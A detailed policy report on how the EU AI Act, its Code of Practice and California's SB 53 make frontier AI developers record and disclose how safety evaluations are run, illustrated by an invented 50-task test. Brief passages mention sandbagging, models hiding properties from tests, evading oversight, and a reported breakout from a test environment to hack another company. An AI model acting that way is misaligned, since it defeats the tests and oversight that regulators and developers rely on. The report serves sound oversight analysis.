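# Statutory reporting of how AI developers run safety evaluations: the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and similar laws

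## What evaluation conduct is, and why results alone do not show it

Companies that develop the most advanced AI models test them, usually before release, for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm. Until 2025 the companies largely decided what to tell outsiders about those tests. Since then the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois have made part of this reporting compulsory. Depending on the law, developers report to a regulator, an auditor or the public. Some duties start only in 2027 or 2028.

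California's SB 53 opens with the legislature's reasons for requiring reports from AI developers. The legislature found that the major developers already published safety documents voluntarily, but that not all of them reported in a way that was "consistent and sufficient" (AGORA's archive copy, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). How useful these reports are to a reader depends on how the developer ran its tests, which test scores do not show.

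A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something hazardous, such as guiding a user through making a pathogen or breaking into a computer network on its own. The tester gives the model a set of tasks that stand in for the real activity, scores the answers and compares the share solved with a limit. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk indicates which abilities matter: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and escape from the control of its developer or user. The harm must come from a single incident and involve more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Under the act, each large developer defines the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose such a risk.

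Evaluation conduct is how someone ran a safety test. It consists of choices that the tester makes before, during and after the run:

- The model version. Developers test at several points during training, so the version in the test may be older than the one that customers get. It may also come with or without the filters and refusal training of the released product.
- The tools. A model that can search the web, run code or use specialist software can often do more than the same model answering from memory.
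- The number of attempts at each task, and whether one success in several attempts counts as a solution.
- Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompting, tools, extra attempts or further training. A model that refuses a hazardous question may still be able to answer it, and a tester who stops at the refusal has measured the refusal.
- Exclusions, meaning the tasks or runs that the tester leaves out of the count, for instance because the software crashed or a question turned out to be faulty.
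- Who ran the test: the developer's own staff, or an external evaluator, an organisation independent of the developer that tests the model itself.

These choices overlap (tools and extra attempts are both forms of elicitation), and regulators know that they matter. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. One of the chapter's recitals calls on developers to consider the software around a model and the computing resources available when it runs, because both can change what the model does.

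### Six tasks out of fifty

An invented example shows how much can depend on conduct. A developer has 50 hazardous tasks and a rule that its model must solve fewer than 20% of them. The model gets one attempt at each task and solves 6. The developer then publishes a single sentence saying that the model solved 12% of the tasks, which is below the limit.

That sentence can be perfectly true and still leave open whether the model is below the limit. Fifty tasks are a small sample, and with a slightly different set of tasks, or simply on another day, the same model might have solved 4 or 9. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range that a method builds so as to contain the true rate in about 95% of cases. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for small samples. With p for the observed share, n for the number of tasks and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends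 are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.12 and n = 50 this comes to 14.7% plus or minus 9.1 points, or about 6% to 24%. The limit of 20% lies inside the interval, so the test cannot rule out that the model's true rate is above it. A larger test would have helped: 12 solved out of 100 is also 12%, but the interval then runs from 7.0% to 19.8%, just under the limit. A reader who sees only "12%" cannot tell the two tests apart. (The calculation also treats the tasks as a random draw from a larger pool of similar ones. If the developer picked them by hand, the real uncertainty may be greater.)

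The number of attempts matters even more. Suppose the model's true chance of solving each task is 12% every time it tries. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is then 0.88^10, or about 28%, so with ten attempts per task it would solve about 72% of the tasks at least once. Even two attempts per task would put it over the limit, at about 23%.

The figure of 72% is an upper bound, because tasks differ in difficulty. If the model always solves the same six tasks and can never solve the other 44, its score is still 12% after ten attempts. If it instead has a 30% chance per attempt on 20 of the tasks and no chance on the other 30, it solves six on average with one attempt per task and about 19, or 39% of the set, with ten. All three models would typically score about 12% in the developer's test, and only repeated attempts would distinguish them. The right number of attempts depends on the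 threat. Someone who can recognise a correct answer can keep asking until the model gives one, while an intruder on a well-guarded network may get only one try.

Other choices would not show in the published figure. The developer may have tested a version from a month before release, and later training may have made the model better at these tasks. The developer may also have started with 58 tasks and dropped eight because the test software kept crashing. If the model could have solved six of those eight, its full score would have been 12 out of 58, or 21%, which is over the limit. A developer could make any of these choices in good faith, and dropping a broken task is often correct, but readers need to know about it to judge it.

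Published results often lack this kind of detail. The best count covers general benchmarks, the public tests of mathematics, coding and similar skills, rather than tests for hazards. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models and checked whether each came with the settings needed to repeat the run, such as the prompt template and the maximum answer length. At least one of these basic settings was missing in 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same test, the outside party had filled in 16.6% of the fields and the developer none.

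The same audit gives some idea of how much the gaps matter. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so nearly all of them had no second figure to compare. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold about half the time. The audit covers only what reached shared databases, so it may miss settings that a developer published elsewhere. Hazard tests may also be better or worse documented than coding tests. Still, developers have the most reason to keep the details of hazard tests private, so it would be odd to assume that those records are complete.

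Even a full record of how an evaluation was run would not prove that a model is safe. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a position paper from the company Lexsi Labs, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out that a model which conceals a property during a test produces the same record as a model which never had it. They accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a capability is present, and often enough to set narrow bounds on what a model can do. They object to using such tests as proof that something, such as a hidden objective, is absent. In the invented example, the six solved tasks are solid evidence of ability. The 44 failures are weaker evidence of inability, and their weight depends on how hard the tester tried to make the model succeed. A record of conduct lets a reader judge that effort.

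### Thresholds and regulators

The reporting laws cover only the developers of the largest models, defined mainly by the amount of computation used in training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", its term for the class with the strictest duties. The three state laws set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

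California also defines a "large frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold and whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the evaluation duties apply only to these developers, while smaller developers of such models must publish a shorter report. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two figures.

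Few developers meet these tests today, but the number of models that do is likely to grow. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter wrote that they had assumed 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will pass the higher American threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

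Outsiders cannot easily confirm how much computation a developer has used, so even whether the law covers that developer depends partly on what the developer reports. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to aim for ones that parties other than the developer can verify.

The European Commission's AI Office is the supervisor in the EU, and developers who sign the Code report their risk assessments to it. In California, the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency, receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. Only the Attorney General can sue for the act's civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. New York assigns oversight to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, and Illinois assigns it to its emergency management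 agency. The Attorney General also has a role in both states.

### Running a test, recording it and showing the record

A law that aims at better evaluations can require the developer to run the test well, to record how it ran the test, or to show that record to someone. In the invented example, a rule about quality might require ten attempts per task on the release version of the model. A rule about records would make the developer write down that it made one attempt, used last month's version and dropped eight tasks, even if no one outside the company ever saw the record. A rule about disclosure would make the developer show the record to a regulator, an auditor or the public.

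A developer can meet one of these demands without meeting the others. It can keep a complete record of a careless test, or run an excellent test without telling anyone how. The EU Code makes all three demands for full risk assessments, but it lets developers run lighter tests between them that need not follow its detailed rules for evaluations. SB 53 relies heavily on disclosure. It requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks and publish summaries of their assessments, but it sets no standard for how to run a test.

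That choice has defenders. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the California approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. On this view, premature rules might lock in bad methods, and disclosure produces the evidence for better rules later. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

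California's government is already considering measures beyond disclosure. In November 2026 an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended state standards for safety and security and mandatory testing by independent auditors, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The legislature has not yet acted on these proposals. In the same week the state's Attorney General sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. He alleges that the environment was "flawed and exploitable". The suit relies on public nuisance and the state's general law against unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A complaint about how a company ran a test can therefore reach a court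 under laws that are not specific to AI.

The defenders of disclosure are right about quality rules, since there is no settled method for testing these models. But their argument works only if the disclosures include conduct. To redo the arithmetic above and see that the claim is weak, a reader needs to know that the developer made one attempt per task, on 50 tasks. A summary of the result doesn't provide that information, however promptly it is published.

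Whether a developer's claim can be checked also depends on who is reading the disclosure. Seth and Sankarapu distinguish between satisfying the letter of a law, which a developer may do through its own attestations and paperwork, and giving an independent party the means to check the claim under comparable conditions. A regulator with the test logs and access to the model might be able to make that check, and an auditor with only the logs could at least compare them with what the developer published. A claim is publicly verifiable only if someone with no special access can confirm or refute it, and a confidential filing, however detailed, does not make that possible.

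The rules take effect at different times. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The act names no start date, so it took effect on the state's default date, 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed amendments that bring it close to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois enacted its law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in two stages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

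| Jurisdiction | Rule | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |
| EU | Code of Practice (voluntary) | Published July 2025 |
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended | 1 January 2027 |
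| Illinois | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |

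## What the EU rules make developers record and send to the AI Office

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate their safety and keep a file on the evaluations, which the AI Office can ask to see. Developers who sign the Code of Practice also agree to send the AI Office a report on each model without waiting for a request, and to follow standards for how to run the evaluations.

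### The file that the Act requires

The binding duties are in Articles 53 and 55 of the Act. They have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market by then, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). They also cover models that a developer offers only inside its own products, because a model counts as being on the market once the developer builds it into a system that it sells or puts into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk.

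Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with this year's amendments marked, gives the current wording. Developers must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The article's other duties are to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. It doesn't specify sample sizes, tools or the number of attempts.

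Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including a description of the testing process and its results. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, they must provide it to the AI Office and national authorities only "upon request". Developers who release a model as open source are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model carries systemic risk.

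Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the file, and its Section 2 adds three items for models with systemic risk. In the copy that DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy, has put online, they are:

- A detailed description of the evaluation strategies, including the results, the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. The developer should use public protocols and tools where they are available, and other methods where they are not.
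- Where applicable, a detailed description of the arrangements for adversarial testing, inside or outside the company, and of changes to the model such as fine-tuning.
- Where applicable, a detailed description of the system architecture.

The annex also contains a general qualification: developers provide this information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model".

This gives officials little to go on when checking how a developer ran its evaluations. The invented developer's model, for example, solved 6 of 50 hazardous tasks, against a limit of 20%. Its file could name the set of tasks, give the metric (the share solved), the criterion (under 20%) and the result (12%), and add a paragraph on how the company looks for weaknesses in its tests. An official could fairly argue that a "detailed description" of a strategy has to include the number of attempts and the version of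 the model, but the annex doesn't mention either of these, or elicitation or excluded tasks.

The Commission could close this gap without a new law. Article 53 lets it amend Annex XI as technology develops by adopting a "delegated act". Such an act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months, a period they can extend by another three. The same article lets the Commission set measurement methods to make documentation "comparable and verifiable". It particularly mentions the points on a developer's use of computation and energy, so the Act's drafters seem to have had those figures in mind more than test results.

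The developer hands over the file only on request, so the AI Office needs to know which models to ask about. Article 52 helps by requiring a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The Commission must then keep a public list of such models, while protecting trade secrets. Developers based outside the EU, which include most of the leading ones, must appoint a representative in the EU. The representative checks that the documentation exists and keeps a copy for the authorities for ten years after the model's release. If it believes the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

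The public receives very little information under these articles. Article 53 requires developers to publish only a summary of the content used for training. The Act's confidentiality rules cover whatever the AI Office obtains about evaluations.

### How the Code turns the file into reports

Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office to aim for regular reports from developers who take part in a code of practice. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns this rather loose aim into detailed commitments. Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts drafted its safety chapter, which contains all the measures and appendices described below.

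Before a signatory reports on any particular model, it sends the AI Office its safety framework, which contains its written rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. The framework describes when the developer will run lighter tests during a model's life and sets out risk tiers with the safeguards each requires. The developer must define the tiers by what a model can do, make them measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. It must also estimate when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier its existing models have reached.

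Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office unredacted access to the framework, and to every update, within five business days of the company's approval. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, so the AI Office should normally have it about a week before release.

In the invented example, the AI Office would therefore probably know about the 20% limit before it learned of the 12% score. If the developer then changed the limit, it would have to explain how and why in a changelog. But a developer may still run its tests first, look at the scores and only then approve a framework with a convenient limit, as long as two weeks remain before the release. Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by registering their criteria before a trial begins, but the Code has no such step.

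Signatories also review their frameworks at least once a year, and the review must list every time the company did not follow its own rules and give the reasons. That list would be useful to a supervisor, but Measure 1.4 refers only to the framework and its updates, so the AI Office may have to request the review.

### Standards for running the tests

The Act requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, without giving further detail. Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3 of the Code are much more specific. Signatories commit to evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art" and suited to the model and the risk. The tests must include open-ended probing for unexpected behaviour as well as fixed sets of tasks. The Code's examples of methods include question sets, simulations and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

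Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond the best practice that developers already accept. This definition avoids making today's methods a fixed requirement. As a result, no one can tell from the Code how many tasks or attempts are enough, and the answer may change from year to year. In the statement accompanying the European Commission's publication of the chapter, the drafters asked for regular reviews, for example every two years, and for continuing guidance from the AI Office between reviews.

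Appendix 3 requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts:

- Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as possible within the test. Among the ways to demonstrate it are large enough samples, measures of statistical significance, repeated runs under different conditions, close reading of the model's outputs and steps to keep test questions out of the training data.
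- External validity means that the results are a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A developer might document how its test environment differs from the real world.
- Reproducibility means that someone else who uses the same data, code and conditions gets consistent results.

The listed methods are examples that a developer "may" use, so a signatory that tests 50 tasks and computes no confidence interval has not automatically broken its commitment. It would have to show in some other way that its result is accurate.

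A test can count as reproducible under the Code even when only a regulator has the means to reproduce it. The Code's definition of reproducibility refers to other researchers and engineers validating the results, but one accepted way to demonstrate it is to release the data, code and elicitation techniques securely to the AI Office.

#### Elicitation and safeguards

The rules on elicitation are the most demanding part of the appendix. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk that a test understates what the model can do. This includes the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse because it detects the test. The Code's examples include more computing time for each answer, better tools and software around the model, fine-tuning and careful prompting.

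Two minimum conditions make this standard more specific. Testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. They must also match how customers will use the model, for instance by giving it the tools that planned products will provide. The European Commission cites the paragraph with these conditions in its guidance on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), though it calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

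How much effort a developer should put into elicitation therefore depends on the threat scenario. Plain prompts and one attempt per task are not enough if the scenario involves a skilled group with money and months to work, but much less elicitation may be needed for a lone amateur with an ordinary account. The developer writes the scenario and can justify a weaker test by describing a less capable attacker, so an official who wants to judge the elicitation also has to judge the scenario.

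Signatories must also test their safeguards, such as filters and refusal training, including under attack. The more a developer relies on its safeguards when deciding that a risk is acceptable, the more thorough the testing must be. A company that relies on a filter to block a dangerous capability must test the filter more thoroughly than a company whose model lacks that capability.

#### The people who run the tests

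Appendix 3 also covers the evaluation team's working conditions. The team needs technical skill and knowledge of the hazard. A doctorate, a widely used evaluation method or three years of relevant work can indicate this expertise. The team must have adequate access to the model, which may include its internal signals and written reasoning. It must also have the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers often have such a version, called "helpful-only", which has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

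As a guide, the Code gives evaluation teams at least 20 business days to design, run and analyse an evaluation for most risks and methods. That is a long time in an industry where companies release new models every few months. The team must also have enough computing power to repeat runs, and enough engineering support to find and fix software bugs or refusals "which might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". Signatories must normally involve external evaluators too, and should give them comparable access and resources.

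All these standards apply only to full risk assessments, and the developer need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate".

### Inside the Model Report

Under Commitment 7, each signatory reports its assessment to the AI Office in a Model Report. One report can cover several models if their assessments only make sense together, and smaller companies may give less detail.

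The report opens with a description of the model (Measure 7.1). The developer explains in general terms how it built the model and how people will use it, including any use in developing or evaluating other models. It lists the versions it offers or uses and how their safeguards and risks differ. It also supplies the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message) and the rules the model is supposed to follow.

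The developer must also give its reasons for proceeding (Measure 7.2). It must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also describe how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

The justification must include the safety margin, which the Code requires developers to leave between their estimate of the risk and the level they would refuse to accept. The margin has to allow for several kinds of error, including tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability. For the invented developer, the margin is the gap between 12% and 20%. The confidence interval runs from 6% to 24%, so sampling error alone could use up that gap and leave no allowance for tests that understated the model's ability.

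Measure 7.3 contains the core of the evaluation record. The developer must provide all results "relevant to understanding the systemic risks" and describe:

- how it conducted the evaluations, and which tests and tasks they involved;
- how it scored them;
- how it elicited the model's abilities;
- how the scores compare with those of humans, where that applies, and across versions of the model and test settings;
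- what access and resources the internal and external testers had.

It must also compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks from the fully elicited model, so a developer cannot report only the reassuring figure for the released product.

For each relevant evaluation, the developer must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, such as the model's complete attempt at a task. These give the AI Office some raw material to compare with the developer's own descriptions. The developer must include any other attempt that materially affects the understanding of a risk. The AI Office can later ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further random samples.

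Measure 7.4 requires the developer to include any available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. If no external evaluator took part in the tests, the developer must explain which of the Code's exceptions applied. Measure 7.5 requires information about developments that could affect risk management more widely, such as a training technique that makes a model's written reasoning harder for people to follow. The report also describes how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months and what new safeguards it intends to add.

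### Deadlines and permitted delays

The Code's deadlines run from the company's own approvals and from the model's release, which the Code calls placing the model on the EU market.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk (AI Act, Article 52) | Within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it |
| Approve the safety framework | Within four weeks of that notification, and at least two weeks before release |
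| Give the AI Office the unredacted framework | Within five business days of approval; the same for updates |
| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Give the AI Office an updated Model Report | Within five business days of approving the update; at least every six months for the developer's most capable models, with exceptions |
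| Keep the evaluation documentation | At least ten years after release |

The AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, except those required by national security laws that bind the developer. This exception could matter for tests of nuclear or biological knowledge that draw on classified material.

This timetable doesn't guarantee the AI Office any time to study the report before the public can use the model. A developer can deliver the report on the morning of the release and still keep its commitment. The Code also doesn't require the AI Office to approve the release, so the developer is reporting a decision it has already made.

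The permitted delay weakens the check further. If the AI Office considers that a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can deliver the full report up to 15 business days (three weeks) late. Until then, it provides an interim report that contains only the reasons for proceeding and the information about wider developments. The evaluation record under Measure 7.3, with its scoring methods and random samples, is not due until the full report, so in the meantime the AI Office would have the developer's argument that the model is safe enough but not the evidence needed to check it.

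A signatory must update the report when it has reason to think that the report's justification no longer holds. This may happen after further training, access to new tools, a serious incident or the arrival of better evaluation methods. If the signatory plans the change, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before it releases the changed model. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time" to do so.

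A developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed or if a more capable model will replace it as the developer's most capable in less than a month. It can also skip the update if the model is what the Code calls "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model on every risk.

### Records on request and summaries for the public

Signatories send some reports unprompted and keep other records that the AI Office can request. Under Measure 10.1, these records include detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, how it fits into larger systems, its evaluations (including their results and strategies), and its safeguards. This list corresponds closely to Annex XI. Signatories must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and be able to justify their choice of methods. They do not have to gather this last information in one place until the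 AI Office asks for it.

Dropping eight tasks from a test would probably count as a key decision in this sense. An official who suspected this had happened could ask for the record, either under the Code or through a formal request for information under the Act. But an official who saw only a set of 50 tasks, with no sign that others had been dropped, might have no reason to ask.

The public receives less information than the AI Office, and under more conditions. Measure 10.2 commits signatories to publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It doesn't specify who decides when publication is necessary, so the developer makes the initial decision. The developer may also remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must include "high-level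 descriptions" of the risk assessment results and the safeguards, but the measure doesn't require the developer to describe how it ran the tests.

A developer can also skip the summary of a Model Report if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from small increases that do not materially add to the risk. It must also not introduce any materially different scenario of harm, and the developer must not know of any other difference that would make it materially more dangerous.

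The reference model must either have gone through the Code's full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. In the second case, it may have no Model Report. The developer must still have good insight into the older model and no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The developer must also explain to the AI Office why the comparison is justified, but the public would not see that explanation or the scores.

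### What a signature changes in law

Signing the Code does not make a developer compliant with the Act. Samwald and colleagues note among the Code's objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Under Articles 53 and 55, developers may rely on a code to show that they meet their obligations until a harmonised standard is published. This is a technical standard that a European standards body draws up at the Commission's request. Following one has a stronger effect than following a code, because it gives the developer a presumption of conformity for whatever the standard covers, meaning that the authorities must assume the developer complies unless they can show otherwise.

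Recital 117 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, makes the same distinction. Under the recital, providers get the presumption of conformity by complying with a published harmonised standard that the AI Office has assessed as suitable.

Commentaries sometimes blur the difference between a presumption of conformity and a way to show compliance. A mirrored copy of Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a presumption of conformity, saying that EU regulators will assume providers who follow the Code meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says more carefully that signatories can show compliance by adhering to the Code, and that this will bring them less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods would.

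The difference may matter little in ordinary supervision, because the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have both confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool. It would matter in a dispute, because regulators could still find that a signatory's evaluations did not reflect the state of the art, even if it had sent every report on time, and having signed the Code would not be a sufficient defence.

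#### The 2026 amendments

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that mainly postpones and simplifies duties for other kinds of AI system. The official text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not change Article 53, Article 55 or Annex XI. The law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) also describes the main obligations for general-purpose models as generally unchanged.

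The Omnibus removed the Commission's power under Article 56 to formally approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, taking the AI Board's opinion into account, and publishes its assessment.

Articles 53 and 55 still require developers who do not adhere to an "approved code of practice" to demonstrate compliance by other means, although the procedure for approving codes no longer exists. The sensible reading is that a favourable assessment by the Commission now counts as approval, but a developer in a dispute might contest this.

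#### Who signed

On 1 August 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and several smaller European companies. The Commission warns that new signatures may take a while to appear.

Many of these companies probably don't have to submit a Model Report, because the safety chapter applies only to the few developers whose models carry systemic risk. Their number depends partly on the threshold of 10^25 training operations, which the European Commission is reviewing, according to its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* page.

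xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Its commitments on safety evaluations are the same as a full signatory's, because the safety chapter contains the rules on both the Model Report and record-keeping.

Meta is the most prominent American developer missing from the list, and no large Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, is on it. The Act still binds these developers if they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU. They must notify the Commission, carry out evaluations and keep the Annex XI file. They must also demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

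The Act does not specify those means. A non-signatory has not promised to attach random samples, to allow 20 business days for a test or to deliver a report by the day of release. The AI Office can ask for the Annex XI file and whatever else it needs to assess compliance, but it receives them only on request. Signing has a drawback for a developer, since the Model Report gives the AI Office detailed commitments to hold the company to. But a company that does not sign has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate, without an agreed description of what counts as adequate.

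### The six tasks in a Model Report

The hypothetical developer's published sentence did not mention how many tasks there were, that the model had one attempt at each, that the version tested was a month old, or that eight tasks were dropped. A Model Report would reveal much of this.

The developer would almost certainly report the number of tasks, since it has to describe the tests and tasks. The AI Office could then calculate the confidence interval even if the developer had not.

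The report should also show that the model had only one attempt at each task. The Code has no explicit rule on attempts per task, but it is hard to describe how a test was run and scored, and how the model's capabilities were elicited, without saying how many attempts were allowed. If the threat is someone who can recognise a correct answer and keep asking until the model gives one, a single attempt would also fall short of the elicitation standard. The AI Office would then have grounds to challenge the test itself as well as the report.

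It is less certain that the AI Office would notice that the developer tested an old version of the model. The developer must list the versions it offers and compare scores across versions, so a careful reader should notice that the tested version is not on the list. However, the Code lets developers reuse earlier work that is "still appropriate". The developer could argue that a month of further training made no difference to these tasks, and the AI Office would need new test results to disprove this.

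The eight missing tasks are the most likely to go unreported. The developer must report all relevant results, but it could reason that a crashed run produced no result. The Code requires resources for finding and fixing bugs that lower the scores, which suggests that the developer should repair the tasks rather than drop them, but it does not require the developer to list exclusions.

The random samples would help only a little. If a developer draws five transcripts at random from a set of N, and k of them reveal a problem, the chance that the five include at least one of the k is

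1 − C(N − k, 5) / C(N, 5)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose that the model refused to answer ten of the 50 tasks. Five samples would then include at least one refusal about 69% of the time, which is a fair chance of showing that the test measured reluctance as well as ability. Now suppose that the scoring software marked two correct answers as wrong, so that the true score was 16%. Five samples would include one of those two answers only 19% of the time. With 20 samples the chance rises to 64%, so the AI Office's right to ask for more is worth having.

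Whether the samples include any dropped tasks depends on which tasks the developer draws from. Five samples drawn from all 58 tasks have a 54% chance of including at least one crash, while five drawn from the 50 tasks it counted have no chance of including one. The Code requires random samples "from each relevant model evaluation" but doesn't settle whether abandoned runs belong to the evaluation. The developer also draws the samples itself, and the AI Office can't confirm from the samples alone that the draw was random.

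The developer could omit a whole evaluation in the same way. If it had run another set of tasks, on which the model scored 30%, and then decided that the set was badly designed, it might leave out the result as not "relevant". A supervisor would probably disagree, since a high score on a flawed test is still a reason to look more closely. But the AI Office sees only the results that the developer has already judged relevant.

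Readers outside the AI Office would learn little more than before. The developer has to give them at most a summary with a high-level description of the results, and the sentence about 12% might well be enough to meet that commitment.

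## What California's SB 53 makes developers publish and file

Most reporting under SB 53 goes to the public, while most reporting under the EU's Code goes to a regulator. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a transparency report. Its only regular filing to the state on risk assessments is a confidential summary about models it uses internally.

### The safety framework

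Section 22757.12(a) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a "frontier AI framework", the act's name for a developer's written rules on catastrophic risk. In AGORA's copy of the act, the framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. Seven of them bear on safety tests:

- defining and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
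- applying safeguards based on the results of those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report;
- assessing the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight;
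- incorporating national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices.

The other three subjects are the security of unreleased models, the response to incidents and internal governance.

Each developer decides its own approach to each subject. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators in the month the governor signed the bill, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer that never uses outside evaluators could satisfy the item on third parties by stating that it uses none.

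SB 53 does not specify how many tasks or attempts a safety evaluation must include, which version of the model to test, or how much effort to put into drawing out its abilities. It uses the word "evaluation" only in its definition of a critical safety incident, which excludes deceptive behaviour that a test was meant to provoke. The item on standards and best practices is the closest to a rule about method, but it only requires developers to describe their own approach.

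A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million. This duty is easier to enforce when the framework is specific, which gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose that one developer promises to test the release version of its model and give it ten attempts at each task, while another promises to use "appropriate methods". Both then give a month-old version one attempt per task. The first has broken its framework and may have to pay the penalty, but the state probably couldn't prove that the second has, even though both ran the same test.

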